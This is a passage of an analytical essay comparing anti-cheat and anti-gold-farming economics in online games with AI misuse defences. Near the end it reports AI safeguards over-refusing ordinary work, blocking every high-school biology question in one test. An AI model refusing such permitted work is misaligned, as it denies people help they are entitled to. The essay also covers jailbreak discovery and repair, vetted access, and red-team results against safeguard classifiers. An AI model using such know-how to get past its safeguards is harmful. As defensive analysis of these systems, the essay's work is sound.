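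The top figure is almost six times the bottom one because nobody knows what share of visitors to a cheat shop buy anything. One check suggests that the estimate is too low. Payment records from a lawsuit showed that the shop Veteran Cheats sold 5,848 cheats for the game Destiny 2 in 19 months, while the method would have given at most 3,699. The estimate also leaves out Asian shops and private sales.

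To measure the defences, the researchers wrote 14 tests and ran them on 11 shooter games. Most tests imitated a single technique that cheats use, such as altering a game file, inserting code into the running game or loading an unapproved driver. The researchers ran the tests in the game's menu and during matches, and recorded whether the anti-cheat software blocked the attempt, crashed the game or banned the account. They then ranked the games by the strength of their defences. For 37 days they also collected data from the status pages where nine cheat shops tell customers whether each cheat is working.

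| Game, strongest defence first | Average share of time cheats were available | Cheats monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | 70% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | 88% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | 83% | 16 |
| The Finals | 83% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | 74% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | 77% | 25 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 72% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 (tied) | 86% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 (tied) | 100% | 1 |
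| Battlefield 1 | 98% | 3 |

Games with stronger defences tended to have more expensive cheats (a correlation of 0.948 with average price), and those cheats tended to be available less of the time (−0.765). A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line, −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means no such relation. The number of players had almost no correlation with price (−0.101). Tom Chothia, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that no game had an unbreakable anti-cheat, but that cheaters had to pay a lot more where the defences were stronger.

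Downtime raises the real price further. A $60 monthly subscription costs $2 per day of working use if the cheat always works and $4 if it works half the time. But a careful or lucky buyer could avoid the downtime. Cheats were on sale for all 11 games, and in every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one monitored cheat was available for the whole period.

The correlation with price is strong, but it is based on only 11 games. If we treat those games as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.99 for price and from about −0.31 to −0.94 for uptime, so the relation with uptime could be anywhere from weak to very strong. For popularity, the data don't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

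Much of the uptime correlation also comes from Valorant, at the top of the table, and two games at the bottom with four monitored cheats between them. Among the six games in the middle, cheats for the better-defended games tended to be available more of the time, the opposite of the overall pattern. The uptime figures come from the sellers, who have a reason to call a risky cheat safe.

The measure of strength has weaknesses too. Collins and colleagues turned a ranking into numbers between 0.1 and 0.9, so they partly chose the size of the gaps between games. They also took punishments into account, which moved Overwatch 2 up because it bans players for lighter offences and requires a new phone number for each account. The study covers only defences on the player's computer, so it leaves out games that rely on analysing play at the server, such as Battlefield 1.

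Some of the paper's smaller correlations contain a mistake. The paper reports that a game's age has a correlation of 0.443 with cheat price but −0.297 with defence strength. Price and defence strength rise together so closely that these two figures cannot both be right for the same 11 games, and the most likely explanation is a wrong sign. The figures for the number of cheats on sale have the same problem. This doesn't affect the main result, but it is a reason not to rely on the smaller correlations.

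Even a true correlation of 0.948 would not prove that defences cause high prices. Players of some games may be willing to pay more for cheats, and the operators of those games may invest more in defence because they face more cheating. The best evidence for a direct effect comes from the timing of updates. Half of the monitored cheats for The Finals went offline within a day of one small update. A few days later, a larger update, described as changing the anti-cheat policy, disabled five cheats for two to seven days.

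Riot stopped updating Valorant over a winter holiday. Koskinas, who writes for the team that runs the game's anti-cheat software, reports in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* that the share of ranked matches with a cheater rose almost exactly when the updates stopped, and briefly reached 10% in Brazil. It fell below 1% worldwide after the updates resumed. People also have more time to play and cheat over a holiday, but that alone would not explain why the increase was so large in one region. Cheap cheats that read the screen had become popular in Brazil, and their makers didn't have to pay to repair them during the few weeks without updates.

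A stronger defence raises the price of cheats, which drives away some customers but brings in more money from each remaining customer for the few developers who can still beat it, much as bans reward the surviving gold farms. Whether these developers end up better off depends on how many customers leave and how much more the cheat costs to maintain. Collins and colleagues didn't measure how many people cheated in each game, so their study can't show how many were deterred.

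### Making an account expensive to lose

An operator can also raise the cost of coming back after a ban. The oldest way is to charge for the game. If a new copy costs $60, a cheater loses $60 with every ban, but honest newcomers have to pay it too. A high price also makes other people's accounts more attractive to steal. In the first half of 2018, CCP banned 5,377 accounts for account hacking, in addition to banning ISK sellers, and began warning players whose passwords had appeared in known leaks.

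Valorant is free, so Riot has to find other ways to make bans deter cheaters. In 2024 the median cheater completed only six matches before Riot banned the account. According to Koskinas, many cheaters responded by cheating as blatantly as possible in the few matches they had. A cheater has no reason to hold back if the next account costs nothing. Riot decided to restore the ranking points that honest players lost in those matches.

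Requiring a phone number costs honest players nothing extra if they already have their own phone, but it excludes people who don't and gives the company more personal data to protect. It also costs rule-breakers very little, because sellers offer temporary numbers that can receive the confirmation message. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes a University of Cambridge index that tracks the prices of these numbers daily across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

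Over the year to July 2025, the average confirmation cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and buyers must show photo ID. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". In the invented gold farm, which earns $2 a day, an American number would delay the break-even point by about three hours and a Japanese one by two and a half days. Phone checks will hardly affect a farm that opens hundreds of accounts, though they may still stop a player who would cheat on impulse but wouldn't look for such a seller.

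A hardware ban blocks the computer as well as the account. The anti-cheat software records serial numbers from several components and refuses new accounts on the same machine. A banned player must replace parts, or disguise them and risk another ban. Collins and colleagues point out that hardware bans also make cheats more expensive to develop, because each test could get the developer's machine banned. But a ban can also block a sibling who shares the computer, or someone who buys it second-hand.

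Internet cafés show how hard it is to penalize the right person. Riot exempts them from its device bans because one cheater could otherwise lock out all later customers. In Turkey, however, Riot found many cafés with cheats installed, sometimes by the owner, and it began to withdraw the exemption from repeat offenders. Blocking a café's internet address causes a similar problem. Zheng notes that a gold farmer can move to another café, leaving the old one blocked.

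National identity numbers are the strongest of these measures. South Korea requires them for online games, so Riot can ban a person rather than a machine. Koskinas calls this "remarkably effective" at keeping cheaters out for longer, because they have to buy a new identity to return. He gives no figures for repeat offences in Korea, so it is hard to say how much longer.

Identity checks also burden other people the most. Every player has to give up some anonymity, people without a national number may be unable to play, and the trade in identities harms those whose details are stolen. A strict rule in one country can also move the problem elsewhere. Riot sees Chinese cheaters avoid the checks by connecting to its servers in other Asian countries. This makes the checks look more successful in China, while players elsewhere meet more cheaters.

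None of these measures keeps everyone out. Koskinas writes that some cheaters will spend thousands of dollars on accounts and hardware, and that even the best hardware bans only delay determined cheaters. The full equipment for reading a game's memory from a second computer can cost more than $1,000. These cheaters are paying for the experience of winning, so the farm's profit formula doesn't apply to them.

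### A price index for AI misuse

Outsiders could measure AI companies' safeguards with an index like the Cambridge one. A rising price for the same misuse would be evidence that a defence was working, while a provider's count of banned accounts is a poor measure of how hard misuse has become. The index would not depend on the provider's own reports.

An index of what it costs to misuse an AI system should measure the cost of each successful result. Suppose an account costs $10 and the provider closes it after 200 fraudulent messages. The account cost is then 5 cents per message. If better detection closes the account after 20 messages, that rises to 50 cents, even though the price of an account hasn't changed. The index would also have to include the resale price of access, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak, and the share of days on which a method works.

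Measuring the cost of misuse would require a separate figure for the cheapest way to get the same result from any model. If an open-weight model can write the same scam messages for 8 cents each, scammers will switch to it long before the hosted model's price reaches 50 cents. The hosted provider's defence would be working, but victims would receive nearly as many messages. They would be better off only if the open-weight model's messages were less convincing.

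Prices also rise when more people want to buy. The Cambridge researchers found that confirmations for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts became more expensive in countries about to hold national elections, probably because influence campaigns needed more accounts. The increase was not a sign of better defences. An AI index would need some measure of how much people were buying, which sellers have good reason to hide.

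The index would be most useful for studying fraud and spam, where people repeat the same act many times for a small profit. It would be less useful for studying attackers who want something other than money. *Security Without Detection* (2025) examines a defence for small connected devices that makes each attack attempt costly. In its calculations, the attacker always spends more than 100 times as much as the defender, enough to deter anyone who values the target at less than $10,000. But the paper excludes governments, for whom another attempt costs almost nothing, and attackers who need only one attempt from this result.

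The same exceptions matter for AI. Closing an account after its first successful misuse takes nothing from someone who needed to succeed only once, such as a person seeking instructions for a weapon. A higher price can still limit such a person if their budget is small. Someone with $1,000 can try 20 times at $50 per attempt. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, they have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. At $500 per attempt they can try only twice, and the chance falls to about 10%. A government agency with a million dollars could still afford 2,000 attempts at that price.

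## Meeting the demand legally and restricting trade

Bans, phone checks and hardware blocks raise a seller's costs. An operator can also target the seller's income without identifying anyone, either by offering buyers a permitted source of the same goods or by stopping characters from handing large amounts of wealth to each other. Several games have tried one or both. These changes serve as natural experiments, because outsiders can compare a game before and after the change, or one server with another. The comparisons are rough, because operators usually changed other things at the same time and most of the figures come from the operators themselves.

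### The harm to players who don't trade

Some of the harm from real-money trading comes from the trade itself, and some comes from the ban on it. The economist Edward Castronova tried to estimate the first kind in *A cost‐benefit analysis of real‐money trade in the products of synthetic economies* (2006), which treats the trade as a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who take no part in it. If some players at a Monopoly board sold each other properties for real dollars, the others would enjoy the game less. In an online game, the players who don't trade would be willing to pay less for a subscription, and some would leave. Castronova put the loss at several million dollars a year for every 100,000 users, or tens of dollars each.

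Those numbers come from a simulation, and he wrote that nobody could give a solid estimate without more data from the industry. Jun-Sok Huhh also used a simulation but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. As Mombiela Laborda explains, Huhh argued that trade can help a game attract the critical mass of players it needs to succeed. Heeks (2010), in *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading*, adds that players can rarely see the trade, so believing that others are buying does more harm than anything they experience. Heeks also doubts that farmers always cause inflation, because prices in EVE Online fell between October 2005 and June 2007 while farmers were active there.

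Castronova's dollar figure is too uncertain to guide policy, but the mechanism he describes is useful for comparing remedies. Legal sales can reduce fraud and theft, but a player who resents others buying swords has as much reason to resent purchases made through the operator. Restricting trade addresses that complaint too, though it also stops friends from giving each other presents.

### Sony's marketplace

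In June 2005, Sony opened Station Exchange on two EverQuest II servers, where players could auction coins, items and characters for dollars. It kept its ban on such sales on the other servers. Sony took 10% of each sale and charged $1 to list an item or $10 to list a character, according to GameSpot. Sony Online Entertainment (2007) announced first-year sales of $1.87 million.

The clearest benefit was less fraud. According to the game designer Raph Koster, who had helped start Sony's study of the marketplace, disputes over item sales had taken up 40% of customer service time, and total service time fell by 30% after the marketplace opened (Koster, in *SOE whitepaper on Station Exchange*). Castronova thought making the trade official had little effect on whether people took part. In Sony's announcement he said, "There's just as much activity, but a lot less fraud."

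The other servers aren't a true control group for the two Exchange servers, because players chose where to play and those who liked trading had a reason to gather on the Exchange servers. Sony also found it nearly impossible to tell how much gold farming went on elsewhere. The study therefore can't show whether the Exchange took customers away from farmers.

Sony then bore some of the losses from fraud. A buyer could pay by credit card, receive the goods and tell the card company that the charge was fraudulent. The card company would take the money back from Sony and fine it as such claims accumulated. In The Escapist's *SOE, Live Gamer Deal*, published more than two years after the launch, Sony's John Smedley put the fines at over $1 million and said that many came from Station Exchange. Sony's 10% commission in the first year would have been about $187,000. The company handed the service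 to a specialist firm and admitted that the service had helped with the problem of outside sellers but had not solved it.

### A ceiling on the price of gold

CCP, which runs EVE Online, chose a design that never pays players in cash. In November 2008 it introduced PLEX, an item worth 30 days of game time, according to CCP's *The Way of the PLEX*. One player buys a PLEX from CCP with real money and sells it for ISK, the game's currency, to another player, who can then play for a month without paying a subscription. Engadget (2011) points out that this ISK comes from people playing normally, so the purchase doesn't directly pay for hacked accounts or bots.

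The case for such a system is that most buyers want the currency but don't want to break rules. At the same price, they will prefer a source that can't get them banned, so illicit sellers have to charge less. Bans raise the sellers' costs, while the legal price limits what they can charge. In the last section's invented gold farm, an account had to bring in $3.67 a day to break even if it lasted 30 days, and $4.33 if it lasted 15. If players could legally buy the gold an account produces in a day for $4, the farm could survive bans after 30 days but not after 15. Without the legal source, the farm could have passed the cost of faster bans on to its customers.

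*CCP's war on illicit RMT* (Nosy Gamer, 2014) shows that illicit sellers charged only slightly less for ISK than it cost to buy legally. On 16 April 2014, a PLEX sold for an average of 719 million ISK, which made the legal price $24.33 per billion ISK. The median price at 18 illicit sellers was $23.92, less than 2% lower. The blog concludes that half the sellers charged more than the legal price, but the median shows that at least half charged less.

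The illicit price of ISK had risen 8.7% in 18 months, after falling by about 14% a year between 2007 and 2011. That suggests ISK had become scarcer on the black market, but the permanent team against bots and sellers that CCP set up in February 2012 may have contributed. CCP had also let players trade game-time codes for ISK since 2006, so November 2008 does not mark the start of legal trade. Sellers can stay in business at a much lower price, as one site did in spring 2018 at $4.32 per billion.

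CCP can lower the legal price of ISK by giving players more uses for PLEX, such as paying to move a character between accounts. Demand for PLEX then rises, so each one sells for more ISK and a dollar buys more ISK. But this can also reduce CCP's income. Nosy Gamer (2025) explains in *New changes to PLEX* that buyers tend to work out how much ISK they need and spend the minimum to get it. A reader of the 2014 post, who needed about three billion ISK a month, had bought six PLEX a month when each sold for 500 million ISK, but only four once the price passed 700 million. The table assumes that a PLEX costs $17.49, the price implied by the 2014 figures.

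| ISK from one PLEX | Legal price per billion ISK | Cost of 3 billion ISK |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | $34.98 | $105 |
| 719 million | $24.33 | $73 |
| 1 billion | $17.49 | $52 |

Unless cheaper ISK attracts enough new buyers, the price that hurts the sellers most also earns CCP less.

Legal supply did not rid EVE of bots. In June 2009, seven months after PLEX appeared, CCP banned about 6,200 paying accounts at once. They were around 2% of active accounts, but the average processing load per user fell by 30%. At the end of 2010 the company was still banning hundreds of accounts a week, according to CCP's *Raging on*. PLEX also gives some players a new reason to run a bot, because they can spend the ISK it earns on game time without dealing with an illicit seller.

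Bot networks can also trade in the token itself. The *PLEX Abnormal Price Fluctuations Announcement* (2023) from EVE Echoes, a mobile version of the game, reports that the operator suspended 96,000 bot accounts in February 2023. Some networks then sold off their ISK and left, while others speculated in PLEX until it ran short.

### Blizzard's two attempts

Blizzard introduced the World of Warcraft Token in April 2015. A player buys it for $20 and sells it for gold to another player, who gets 30 days of game time. Blizzard sets the gold price according to supply and demand and guarantees the seller the price quoted when the token is listed. Nobody can sell a token twice, which prevents the speculation seen in EVE Echoes. Blizzard also earns more from a token than from a monthly subscription, which cost $15. In May 2015 Blizzard banned a large number of bot users, so either measure could have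 caused any change in the black market that spring.

In June 2012, Blizzard opened a real-money auction house in Diablo III, a game about killing monsters for better equipment. It hoped to give players a safe alternative to outside sellers. But it set a minimum price for gold, so outside sellers could undercut the official market. The game's auction houses also made fighting feel pointless, even for players who never cheated, because they could get better equipment by shopping.

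Blizzard replaced legal supply with a restriction on trade. It closed both the real-money auction house and its in-game gold version in March 2014, and around the same time it prevented players from trading most of the best items and made monsters drop more useful ones. The closure was only one of the good reasons players had to prefer the new game.

### RuneScape turns free trade off and on

RuneScape provides the best evidence on trade restrictions because its operator, Jagex, imposed one and later removed it. Jagex stopped characters from giving away much more than they received, starting with most new accounts in December 2007 and extending the rule to everybody in January 2008. Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes* set the limit at a gain or loss of 3,000 coins every 15 minutes.

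Under the limit, delivering the five million coins that $20 bought in mid-2008 would have taken 1,667 legal trades and more than 17 days without a break. A seller couldn't speed this up by using many characters, because the limit also applied to the customer. Jagex later allowed paying members a larger margin, linked to the quests they had completed (Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal*).

Jagex also had to close other routes. A seller could drop coins on the ground for a customer to pick up, or let the customer kill the seller's character and take its belongings. Jagex hid valuable dropped items from other players and changed what happened when a character died. This ended the old Wilderness, a popular area where players fought for each other's possessions. Koster's *Does trading suck?* argues that to end the trade completely, a designer would have to remove every way for players to help each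 other, including healing.

About a year later, Jagex's co-founder Andrew Gower wrote in the company's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A* that botting, illicit trade and credit card fraud were at some of the lowest levels he had ever seen. He admitted that some illicit trade continued, as the mid-2008 price also suggests. The restrictions also hurt honest players. When Jagex held a vote on restoring free trade and the Wilderness, more than 91% of 1.2 million votes were in favour (Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011)). Gold sellers also had good reason to vote yes, but they are unlikely to explain such a large majority.

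Jagex restored free trade to RuneScape in February 2011. By October, its *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* had called the resulting rise in botting "inevitable" and admitted that the company was losing. That month Jagex banned 1.35 million free accounts and 150,000 paying ones, giving up $750,000 a month in subscriptions, according to Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012). Within a year, there were as many bots as before the bans.

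Bots fell when Jagex restricted trade and returned when it lifted the restriction, which is stronger evidence that the restriction worked than a single change would be. The evidence still rests on Jagex's own account, and bot software may have improved in the three years between the two changes. In November 2011 Jagex tried a narrower rule in RuneScape. New free accounts could give away only 25,000 coins a day until their owners bought a membership, while existing players could trade as before. A farm would have needed 200 such accounts to deliver five million coins in a day. This rule seems better than the first restriction because it mainly affects accounts that a farm can create for free.

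In September 2013, Jagex began selling Bonds, which gave players a legal way to buy coins. A Bond cost $5, and players could trade it for coins or exchange it for 14 days of membership. They had to pay a tax of 10% of a Bond's market value before reselling it, according to Jagex's chief executive, Mark Gerhard, who posted as Mod MMG (2013, *An Important Message from Mod MMG*). MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system* reported that the wealth generated by gold farming fell by more than 80%, but it quotes only Jagex staff. Jagex had also begun using new detection software that year, which by its own account found bots within hours (Mod MMG, *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*). Bonds may have caused much of the drop, but nobody can tell how much. Years later, Jagex announced new measures against illicit trade because buyers were still creating demand for it (*Game Integrity*).

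### Buyers a legal source can't win over

Sellers who steal coins from other people's accounts, or pay for game accounts with stolen credit cards, have very low costs and can undercut almost any legal price. A permitted source therefore attracts customers who value safety, but those who care mostly about price will still buy on the black market.

Other buyers want something the operator won't sell. Players can get currency through PLEX, but not a stranger to play their character overnight. PLEX also doesn't help people who want to earn money, since a farmer can't pay wages in game time. In Old School RuneScape, a separate version of RuneScape, many players wanted to gamble. After Jagex closed the Duel Arena, where they bet on fights, in 2022, players turned to "deathmatching", in which the winner keeps the loser's equipment. Jagex linked this to illicit trade as well, according to GamesRadar's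 *After burning down an iconic MMO casino*. Cheats are the extreme case, because the operator of a shooter can't sell permission to see through walls without spoiling the game for everyone else.

### Vetted access to AI models

A security engineer testing her employer's systems may ask an AI model to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, and an intruder would ask for the same thing. If the safeguards block both requests, the engineer has a reason to look for a jailbreak. Under vetted access, the provider relaxes some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, so she can get this help with permission.

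OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals can join by verifying their identity, and companies can apply for their teams. Approved users face fewer obstacles in defensive work but still may not use the model to steal data or attack systems without permission.

Anthropic offers two versions of the same model. Claude Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos.

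Vetted access programmes for defenders can draw honest customers away from people who sell jailbreaks, and they can also make detection easier. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 requests a day, 950 from defenders and 50 from attackers, so only 5% of the flags are correct. If 800 of the defenders' requests move to a vetted service, 200 flagged requests remain, and 25% of them come from attackers. Investigators then spend much less time on false alarms, even though the classifier itself has not improved.

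Vetted access doesn't help people who just want cheaper AI. Providers also have less room to cut prices than CCP. The ISK that a PLEX buyer receives comes from another player and costs CCP nothing, whereas AI providers pay for the computing power behind every answer.

A programme for security researchers doesn't help programmers in countries that a provider excludes, because the provider objects to their location, not their requests. Most want help with ordinary code, which the provider would sell them if they lived elsewhere. Their payments help support the resellers in China, and malicious users can hide among these programmers. The provider could draw many of them away from resellers by selling to vetted customers in those countries. But if the block is meant to keep advanced AI from a rival state's companies, selling to those companies would defeat its purpose. Vetting would also have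 to distinguish a busy programmer from someone collecting answers for distillation.

No provider can license a ransomware gang, a romance scammer or someone trying to make a nerve agent. Legal supply can affect them only by taking other customers away from the sellers they depend on. A seller with a few rich criminal clients might survive by charging them more.

### Who gets in, and what gets out

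The main objection to vetting is that it makes a private company the judge of who may do security or biology research. A large, well-known firm can apply easily. An independent researcher, or the only IT employee at a small hospital, may have no credentials that the company recognises, although criminals attack small hospitals too. Some applicants may also be the company's competitors. A published standard for approval and a right of appeal to a human reviewer would help.

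Under RuneScape's quest rule, Jagex gave members more freedom to trade based on what they had done in the game, without asking who they were. An AI provider could similarly relax its safeguards in steps for users who earn trust through a long record of legitimate work. This would be fairer to people without credentials. But a patient attacker could also build up a record, just as a gold farm can level up a character, so this approach suits moderate permissions better than the most dangerous ones.

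Approved users may also leak or resell their access. Suppose a provider approves 10,000 people, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of passing on access, through dishonesty or a stolen password. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63%. Stricter vetting lowers the risk from each person but also makes access scarcer, which raises the price a dishonest user can get for it.

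A provider can make it hard for an approved user to keep reselling access by tying each account to a physical security key and watching for one account that behaves like several people. That user has also given a real name and may lose a job as well as the account. But the provider has less control than Jagex, which could limit every transfer of coins because each one passed through its servers. An approved user can copy a model's answer into an email, and the provider will never see who receives it.

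## Exploits in games and jailbreaks in AI

Bans, phone checks and vetted access control who can use a service, but they don't repair flaws in it. If an operator bans a player who has found a way to copy coins, everybody else who knows the method can still use it, and the banned player can use it again from a new account. Fixing the flaw stops all of them, including people the operator never identified. But a fix doesn't remove the coins they have already copied or take back the money they made, so an operator usually needs bans as well.

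### How a game creates goods from nothing

When one character gives another a sword, the server has to delete it from the giver's belongings and add it to the receiver's. If a fault lets the server add the sword without deleting the original, there are now two swords. Players who discover such a fault can repeat the transfer as often as they like.

The first people to sell copied items gain the most. Suppose a sword sells for 100 coins, and copying doubles the number on sale each day and halves the price. A sword sold on the first day brings 100 coins, but one sold on the fourth brings about 12. Exploiters therefore have good reason to keep the method secret, even from other exploiters.

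For years, a few groups in EVE Online exploited a bug that gave them goods without using any materials. Players there can build starbases, where a reactor turns raw materials into more valuable ones and a silo stores the results. CCP Lilith (2009) explains in *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* that, to save computing time, the server skipped its hourly check of any reactor that had nothing feeding into it, since such a reactor should not have been running. But a reactor that was running when its supply was cut off kept its old record of having produced something, so the server went on adding goods to the silo every hour.

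The fault had probably existed since starbases first appeared, but starbases were expensive to run, so for a long time it was hardly worth using on a large scale. A change to the game in late 2006 increased demand for the materials, and the groups that knew about the fault began to expand. By early 2008 they were copying on an industrial scale.

CCP discovered the fault that December. It found 232 reactors producing free goods at 178 starbases, which belonged to seven corporations (player-run organisations). Three of these corporations had made 88% of the estimated profit of 6.7 trillion ISK. Two, including the one with the most reactors, had sold their proceeds for real money. CCP estimated the total profit, including that from reactors that had already shut down, at 6 to 12 trillion ISK.

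The 6.7 trillion was only about 0.7% of a year's trade in EVE, but it came from a handful of materials. CCP roughly estimated that the exploit supplied 35% of the market for one of them, ferrogel, Engadget reported. The price of ferrogel fell for most of 2008, so honest producers earned less without knowing why. CCP saw little sign of the exploit in market data, because demand for these materials was growing anyway and the extra supply looked like part of the same trend.

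Players had warned CCP three times, twice in October 2005 and once in October 2007. Staff treated each report as a problem with one player's starbase. They closed one bug report because testers couldn't reproduce the fault, and they filed another as a possible exploit but never investigated it.

CCP made a simple repair, and the server now checks every reactor, whether or not anything feeds into it. CCP also searched its database for reactors with output but no supply, and found every starbase using the exploit at that moment. Its staff destroyed all 178, banned 134 accounts, and confiscated ships and ISK. The banned players included some who had only moved the goods or laundered the money.

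### Cleaning up after a public exploit

Secrecy broke down much faster in Amazon's MMO New World. In November 2021, players posted on the game's forums about a way to copy furniture and other valuable items, and one showed how easy it was to repeat. Amazon deleted the details and stopped all trading between players, for the second time in the game's short life, according to Inven Global. The trading halt kept the copies from spreading to more players, but it also stopped innocent players from trading.

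Amazon permanently banned more than 1,200 players for this exploit and a similar one. PC Gamer's *New World permabans over 1200 accounts for duping exploits* quotes the company as saying that the first round of bans, aimed at the worst offenders, removed more than 80% of the copied value. As in EVE, a few people held most of it. Amazon's community manager, Luxendra, wrote that the company later removed 98% of the rest. If both figures are right, less than half a percent of the copied value was left. It belonged to players who had found the fault by accident and had not exploited it, and Amazon did not ban them.

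An operator that can't trace the copies can use a rollback, which restores the whole game to a state saved before the exploit. This removes every copy, but honest players also lose everything they have done since. The company running RF Online in the Philippines chose a rollback because it didn't have time to separate the copies from legitimate goods. It estimated that the oversupply of currency had reached as much as 500%, according to Engadget's *RF Online server rollback combats cheaters and 500% inflation*.

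A good fix can also cover faults that nobody has found yet. In the small online game Legend of Ares, players found a way to log in to the same character twice and used it to copy goods. The developers blocked the double login and also changed the game so that, if somebody found another way to log in twice, it would no longer copy anything (Legend of Ares, *Duplication Incident Report*).

### Reporting, selling or hoarding

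A player who finds a way to copy goods can report it, sell copies as fast as possible, or quietly hoard them. Hoarding keeps prices high and attracts less attention, but the operator may confiscate the hoard when it fixes the fault. Two of the seven EVE corporations had spent most of their profits on more reactors, and lost those reactors when CCP destroyed the starbases.

Some companies offer a bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw. If the finder cares only about money, the bounty has to be larger than the income the finder expects to make before the operator fixes the flaw. Suppose that selling copies brings in *a* dollars on the first day, that falling prices reduce each day's income to a fraction *r* of the day before, and that the flaw has a chance *s* of surviving from one day to the next. The expected income is then

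a / (1 − rs).

The table uses invented figures, with an income of $300 on the first day.

| Who knows about the flaw | Income kept from day to day (r) | Chance of surviving each day (s) | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful seller | 99% | 99% | about $15,100 |
| A small group | 90% | 95% | about $2,100 |
| Readers of a public forum | 60% | 70% | about $500 |

A $3,000 bounty is enough for a member of the small group but far too little for the careful seller. The operator could offer five times as much or get better at noticing the exploit. If better monitoring cut the careful seller's daily chance of survival from 99% to 90%, the seller's expected income would fall to about $2,750, less than the bounty. The risk of losing a valuable account or being sued lowers the necessary bounty further.

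The operator also has to stop people from selling copies for a month and then collecting the bounty. It can check its logs and refuse to pay anyone who has already profited.

Some people will report a flaw without being paid, as the three players in EVE did. CCP needed staff who recognised what those reports meant, and offering a bounty would not have provided those staff.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to fix

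Someone who discovers a jailbreak can also report it, sell it or save it for later. But a jailbreak doesn't lose value the way a sword in a game does when players copy it. If a hundred people use a jailbreak to get help with a cyberattack, the help is still about as useful to each of them. They have less reason than people exploiting a game to keep the method secret, although heavy use makes the provider more likely to notice it.

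The provider has no equivalent of a rollback either, because the user may already have copied the answer.

The largest difference is in the repair. CCP's programmers could find the mistaken rule and remove it. Nobody wrote a rule that makes a model answer a jailbreak. The model's behaviour comes from its parameters, and a developer changes it by training the model on more examples or by training a classifier to block the request. Either method can miss a reworded version of the jailbreak, or block harmless requests that resemble it. (Some jailbreaks are ordinary software bugs, such as a fault that stops the classifier from seeing part of a conversation, and programmers can fix those exactly.)

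Both problems affected the repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When the US government learned of the jailbreak Amazon had reported, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). The suspension lasted almost three weeks. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gives no figure for variants of the technique, which would test the repair better.

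The jailbreak was probably minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws without the jailbreak. This comparison is part of a severity scale that Anthropic has drafted with other companies. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily someone could get hold of them. For example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in 2021, before anyone knew about the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner can find it. A shared scale should help companies avoid CCP's mistake of treating an important report as routine, although a company scoring a jailbreak of its own model has a reason to score it low.

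Anthropic also makes its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them reaches harmless material, not dangerous material. It calls this a safety margin. The margin also blocks honest users' requests, especially in biology, where Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives to release Fable 5. An anonymous test on seconds0.pages.dev gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions, and the safeguards blocked 43 of them. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, so a biology teacher would have found the model almost useless. The overall rate of 36% means little because the tester chose the mix of subjects.

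### How well safeguard classifiers work

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on classifiers. It trains its constitutional classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer without the request. It refused 0.38% of users' requests and required 23% more computing.

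*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors. The first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look innocent on its own. The second saved money by having a small classifier check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. While a model writes an answer, it calculates long lists of numbers. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to score how dangerous the exchange looks. The model calculates the numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

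Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each version. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Requests refused in normal use |
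|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Answer read with request | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system costs about a fortieth as much as the most expensive one, which makes it much easier to justify checking every conversation.

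Refusals fell less than the paper's main comparison suggests. It sets the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% against the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% of requests when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Still, 0.05% is only one request in 2,000, and the rate of wrongful refusals is lower because some of those refusals must have been correct. These classifiers cover only weapons of mass destruction, and Fable 5's wider safeguards block far more.

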